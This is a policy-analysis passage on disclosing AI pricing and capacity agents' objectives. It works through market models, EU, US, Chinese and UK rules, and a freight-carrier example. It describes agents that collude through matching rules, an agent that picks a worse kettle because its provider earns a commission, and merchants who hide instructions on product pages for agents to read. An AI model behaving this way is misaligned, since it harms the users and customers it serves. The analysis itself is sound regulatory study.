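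Counterparties can exploit an objective even if nobody chose it for strategic reasons. Suppose a shopping agent gives each kettle 10 points per star of its average customer rating and subtracts its price in euros. A merchant can gain 3 points by cutting the price by €3 or by adding 0.3 stars with fake reviews. If the reviews cost less than €3 per kettle sold, buying them is more profitable than cutting the price. The merchant needs the agent's exact weights to make that comparison.

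An agent's user is normally its principal, so users most need to know about objectives added by someone else, such as one of Stocker and Lehr's "shadow principals". A haulier that learns its supplier has built a preference for market share into the agent can remove that preference or change supplier. Either step reduces objective distortion in any kind of market, because the effect doesn't depend on how rivals respond.

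However, a notice to users may also reach rivals. A haulier can keep its supplier's description of an agent confidential, but any merchant can install a consumer shopping app and read its notices, so drafters should treat consumer notices as public. Public access matters little if a notice reveals that a merchant pays the app's owner, but it matters a lot if the notice reveals the most a user would pay.

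Regulators can read several firms' filings together. An instruction to sell 15 units if the rival has a matching rule is hard to assess without seeing the rival's rule. A regulator could recognize the match even if one firm wrote "fifteen" and the other wrote "15".

### What confidential disclosure gives up

If firms disclose their agents' objectives only to a regulator, rivals cannot respond to them, so the market stays close to the hidden-objective benchmark. The regulator still gets a fixed statement to compare with the agent's records. If lying in a filing is an offence, the regulator can punish a false statement without proving that the firm harmed competition.

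Whether customers are better off with confidential filings than with public disclosure depends on the market. With confidential filings, they avoid a loss of 43 in the earlier price-setting example but miss a gain of 352 in the quantity market.

Confidentiality also stops honest firms from proving to customers or to one another how their agents behave. Neither of the two hauliers competing for a port slot, for example, can check that the other's agent has stopped flooding the booking system. And if the regulator is short of staff and misses a problem, nobody else can read the filings and notice it.

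A small risk of leaks does not undo the protection. If the owners in the quantity market think there is a 2 per cent chance that both filings will leak before their agents act, each would cut its agent's perceived cost by about 0.3, compared with 12 under public disclosure.

### Existing and proposed laws

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to keep a technical file for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the file's contents, which include "what the system is designed to optimise for". This is unusually close to requiring developers to state an agent's objective.

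The Act is in force, but these duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The duties cover high-risk uses, which include recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, so most agents that set prices or choose how much to sell are exempt.

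Annex IV does well on several of the earlier criteria for reliability. The file must identify the system's version, any third-party tools and the other AI systems it can interact with. It must also contain signed and dated test reports and a record of changes. But the tests mainly cover accuracy, robustness and discrimination, and do not show whether an agent competes as its stated objective suggests. The developer also writes the file before selling the system, so it may not mention that an insurer later told the agent to win market share.

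The file goes to the authorities, so rivals have little to react to. The file could help a regulator find a bias that a developer built into many firms' agents, but it is less useful for finding the instructions each firm added.

The *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (S. 232), a U.S. Senate bill, would combine confidential reports with notices to customers. Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight colleagues introduced it on 23 January 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

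Under the bill, the Attorney General or the Federal Trade Commission could ask a firm for a written report on its pricing algorithm. The firm would normally have 30 days to reply, and a senior executive would have to certify the report under penalty of perjury. The term "pricing algorithm" also includes software that decides output or availability, so the bill would cover agents in both quantity-setting and price-setting markets.

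The report must explain the "rules or processes" that the algorithm uses, but the bill does not mention objectives. A firm might describe how its agent uses demand forecasts and leave out that the agent is rewarded for each unit sold. The report must also cover changes made between the request and the certification, but not later ones, so a firm could change its agent's instructions the day after certification without making the report false.

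The bill doesn't stop a firm from publishing its own report. In the quantity market, an owner might try to use the executive's sworn statement to convince a rival that the owner's agent will sell heavily. If the rival believed it, the owner could earn 448 instead of 400. A sensible rival would notice that the report doesn't lock in the objective, but a bill that did lock it in would need to specify whether firms could publish their filings.

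The customer notices reveal less. A firm with annual revenue of at least $5 million would have to tell customers before they buy that an algorithm sets or recommends the price. It would also have to say if the algorithm charges customers different prices, and name any outside developer. Customers could use this to shop around, but would not learn the algorithm's objective. Rivals might learn more from the developer's name if they already know that its software is designed to prioritise market share.

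The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is about an agent's loyalty to its user. The Commission presented it on 11 November 2026 to replace 27 national sets of rules on unfair commercial practices with a single EU regulation. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

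*Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains how Article 26 would apply to software that makes contracts for consumers. Users would choose whether to approve every purchase, only some or none. Whatever they chose, if the agent's provider receives payment for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask for approval.

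Suppose one kettle is worth €20 more to the user than it costs and another is worth €17 more, but the agent's provider earns €4 if the user buys the second. An agent that gives the provider's earnings the same weight as the user's gain scores the second kettle at €21 and the first at €20. It picks the second, which leaves the user €3 worse off than the first would have. A user who knows about the payment can refuse the agent's choice.

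Asking for approval also takes the user's time. If each request takes €1 worth of it, the rule leaves the user better off only if more than one in three of these paid proposals is worse than the alternative. The user may find that hard to judge, because a notice of a payment to the provider does not show how much weight the agent gives the payment.

The rule could still reduce distortion by changing how providers earn money. William Fry points out that an agent funded by commissions would have to ask for approval before each purchase, while one funded by subscriptions would not. Some providers might give up commissions to offer a more convenient service. The effect is less clear for a retailer's own assistant, which has an obvious interest in selling the retailer's products and might never be able to buy them without approval.

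Article 26 sensibly does not require agents to disclose a consumer's spending limit to merchants. Disclosing a limit of €150 would probably do little to help a consumer bargain in the way Schelling's house buyer used his bet, because users could change their instructions at any time and a merchant would have little reason to believe that the limit was final.

The proposal does less about merchants who manipulate an agent. William Fry notes that the ban on deceptive interfaces addresses interfaces that mislead consumers and does not mention instructions hidden on a product page for an agent to read. Publishing an agent's exact scoring formula could make such manipulation easier. Article 34 is more cautious. It lets courts and authorities order firms to disclose how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets.

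China's rules on recommendation algorithms come closer to public disclosure. Since March 2022, they have required online services to publish the basic principles, purpose and main workings of these algorithms. The rules cover scheduling as well as search rankings and personalised feeds, so they may apply to a platform that matches loads to lorries. But rivals would learn almost nothing from a stated purpose such as "matching loads efficiently".

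UK regulators mostly rely on powers to demand information, and firms have no general duty to publish an AI agent's objective. The Competition and Markets Authority can require large digital firms it has designated under a 2024 law to carry out tests. The Financial Conduct Authority can ask firms that trade by algorithm to describe their strategies and limits. A public register calls for caution because the competition authority warned in 2021 that automated pricing and better price data could help firms collude by making it easier to detect and respond to cheating.

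### Exact weights or broad limits

A register could publish each agent's exact objective or only the range it falls in. Suppose it shows that a firm in the quantity market has cut its agent's perceived cost by between 10 and 20. Cutting it by more than 10 would cost the owner money because rivals couldn't see the extra cut, so the owner will choose 10 and rivals will expect that. A published range therefore commits a firm only to the bottom of that range.

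The table shows what happens if both firms choose from ranges that start at zero and have equal widths.

| What the register shows | Cut each firm chooses | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 12 | 52.0 | 288 |
| Ranges of 10 | 10 | 53.3 | 311 |
| Ranges of 15 | 15 | 50.0 | 250 |
| Ranges wider than 30 | 0 | 60.0 | 400 |

Vaguer disclosure does not always reduce distortion. With ranges of 15, the firms can credibly choose only 0 or 15, and both choose 15. If the ranges are wider than 30, the smallest visible distortion is too large to be worthwhile, and the price stays at 60. To choose a width that produces this outcome, a regulator would need a good estimate of demand and costs.

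A published limit, such as a promise that an agent will never sell at a loss, works similarly. Rivals will expect the firm to choose whatever suits it best within the limit. Limits and wide ranges do protect some information that exact objectives can reveal, such as a firm's true cost.

Publishing only an industry average, as Schelling's statistical bureau did, can still reveal what firms need to know about their rivals. With two firms, each can work out the other's figure by doubling the average and subtracting its own. With three, each can work out its rivals' total, which may be all it needs. Suppose three firms in the quantity market have an average cut of 4 and firm B has made no cut. B then knows that its rivals' cuts add up to 12. The rivals will sell 36 units between them whether one has cut by 12 or both have cut by 6, so B's best choice is to sell 12 either way.

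### Immediate or delayed publication

Delaying publication weakens the commitment but may not remove it. Suppose firm A in the quantity market must keep the same objective for a year, and the register publishes it after six months. A loses money in the first half of the year because B has not yet responded, then gains in the second half after B cuts its sales. If B's agent is undistorted, the delay reduces A's best cut in perceived cost from 15 to about 7.

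If the register publishes objectives only after they expire, rivals cannot respond to them directly. But a firm that renews the same objective every year can still build a reputation for pursuing it. The American pay rule suggests that this could matter, since companies adopted sales targets before rivals could read about them. Late publication is therefore safest where firms often change their objectives for ordinary business reasons.

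Delay also makes matching rules harder to use. An agent that can read only last year's filing cannot check whether its rival has the same rule today. The firms might instead collude by watching each other's prices or sales. Researchers and customers could still use old filings to find out why prices changed or whether an agent had favoured someone else's interests.

Delaying disclosure would be a poor choice for conflicts of interest, because a shopper needs to know about a commission before buying. The same rule could require immediate notices to users and delayed publication of the full objective.

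### Whether to restrict conditional objectives

If firms must publish their objectives immediately, they may use the register to coordinate. In the quantity market, matching rules raised the price to 70. A disclosure rule could therefore also ban objectives that restrain competition, but such a ban would be hard to word.

Requiring firms to publish their agents' objectives would open a gap in S. 232, a bill that would ban pricing algorithms that use nonpublic data from competitors. Published objectives would be public data, so a competitor's agent could read them without breaking this ban. Existing competition law would still apply, but prosecutors might have to show that the firms had reached an agreement.

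In a quantity market, a complete ban on agents using rivals' filings would go too far. It would return the market to the hidden-objective benchmark, and customers would lose what they gain from publication.

A narrower ban could cover an agent that holds back only if its rival does the same, or that is rewarded when its rival earns more. Firms could apply for an exemption if their restraint leaves customers no worse off, as in the port example. The ban would not stop price-setting firms from raising prices with a simple charge per unit. In those markets, confidential disclosure is a better protection.

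Penalties may also need to be higher when disclosure is public. Under S. 232, the penalty for using nonpublic competitor data could equal the full price of everything sold with the algorithm. In the quantity market, a similar penalty for matching rules would be 1,050 per firm (15 units at a price of 70). With a one-in-ten chance of detection, the expected penalty would be 105.

This would deter firms whose objectives were otherwise hidden, since matching rules would raise each firm's profit by only 50, from 400 to 450. It would not deter firms under public disclosure, where matching rules would raise each firm's profit by 162, from 288 to 450. Public disclosure makes collusion more attractive partly because it makes ordinary competition less profitable.

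### A rule for freight firms

Suppose a government proposes requiring every freight firm to publish the objective of any agent that decides how much capacity to offer. Firms would have to file within a day of setting an objective, but could change it whenever they like. The government hopes to lower freight rates.

None of the EU texts would do this. A capacity agent is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. Most hauliers' customers are businesses, and Legal 500's *Dark Patterns, Free Trials And Cancel Buttons* (2026) explains that the Digital Fairness Act would not cover firms that sell only to other businesses. S. 232 would cover capacity agents in the United States, but its reports would be confidential.

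Two carriers run lorries between a port and an inland city. Their services are similar but not identical. Each carrier's AI agent decides how many lorries and drivers to reserve three months ahead, and the carrier then charges whatever rate fills the lorries. When one carrier opened a new depot and added lorries, the other reserved fewer. This suggests that the carriers' capacity choices are strategic substitutes, in which case publishing the agents' objectives should encourage more aggressive objectives and lower rates.

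We can make a rough estimate using the demand from the earlier price-setting example, with each unit of price worth €100. Rates are per load, net of fuel and drivers' pay. When objectives are hidden, each carrier charges €1,320 and takes about 20 loads a day. If both publish a bonus for each load and keep to it, the rate falls to about €1,220. Their customers gain about €4,200 a day, and the two carriers together lose about €1,600 a day.

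The proposed rule would probably not achieve this, because a carrier could publish an aggressive objective and replace it the same day. The government should require each objective to stay in place until the quarter's capacity is fixed, and have an independent party check the agents. A carrier that secretly returned its agent to profit maximisation would gain only about €110 a day, or €10,000 over the quarter. If the chance of detection were one in ten, a fine of a little over €100,000 would deter it.

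Conditional objectives are a bigger danger. If the agents agreed to hold back capacity through matching rules, the rate could rise to €1,650. Customers would then lose about €12,000 a day compared with hidden objectives, almost three times what they could gain from the publication of simple objectives. If the chance of this is more than about one in four, customers would be better off if objectives stayed hidden.

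The evidence from managers and experiments weakens the case further. Large American companies moved towards sales targets after the pay rule, but most student owners in Berlin did not distort visible objectives. If the gain to freight customers were only half the estimate, a 15 per cent chance of matching rules would cancel it. The rule therefore needs the narrower ban on conditional objectives, and the regulator needs confidential access to full prompts and records to enforce it.

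The extra lorries could also harm people along the route. Together the carriers would run about two more loads a day, and the combined gain to carriers and customers would be about €1,270 for each extra load. Pollution, noise and road damage would outweigh this gain only if they cost more than that per trip, which seems unlikely. The carriers' profits before overheads would fall by only about 3 per cent, so the rule should not drive out a healthy firm.

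On these facts, the government should adopt the amended rule instead of the proposed one. Carriers would publish only a simple objective, keep it fixed for the quarter and disclose the rest to the regulator. A trial on a few routes would show whether carriers reserve more lorries.

The conclusion depends on carriers having to reserve capacity in advance. If they could instead hire any number of lorries each morning at the same cost, an agent would quote a rate and then hire the lorries it needed, so the carriers would compete on price. The table uses the same customers and costs in both cases.

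| How carriers obtain lorries | Rate with hidden objectives | Rate with published simple objectives | Effect on customers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve them for the quarter | €1,320 | €1,220 | Gain €4,200 |
| Hire them each morning | €1,100 | €1,200 | Lose €4,300 |

If carriers can hire lorries each morning, even the amended rule would raise rates, so the government should keep the objectives confidential. It can find out whether carriers can hire this quickly by reading their hire contracts and checking how soon they added lorries the last time demand rose unexpectedly.
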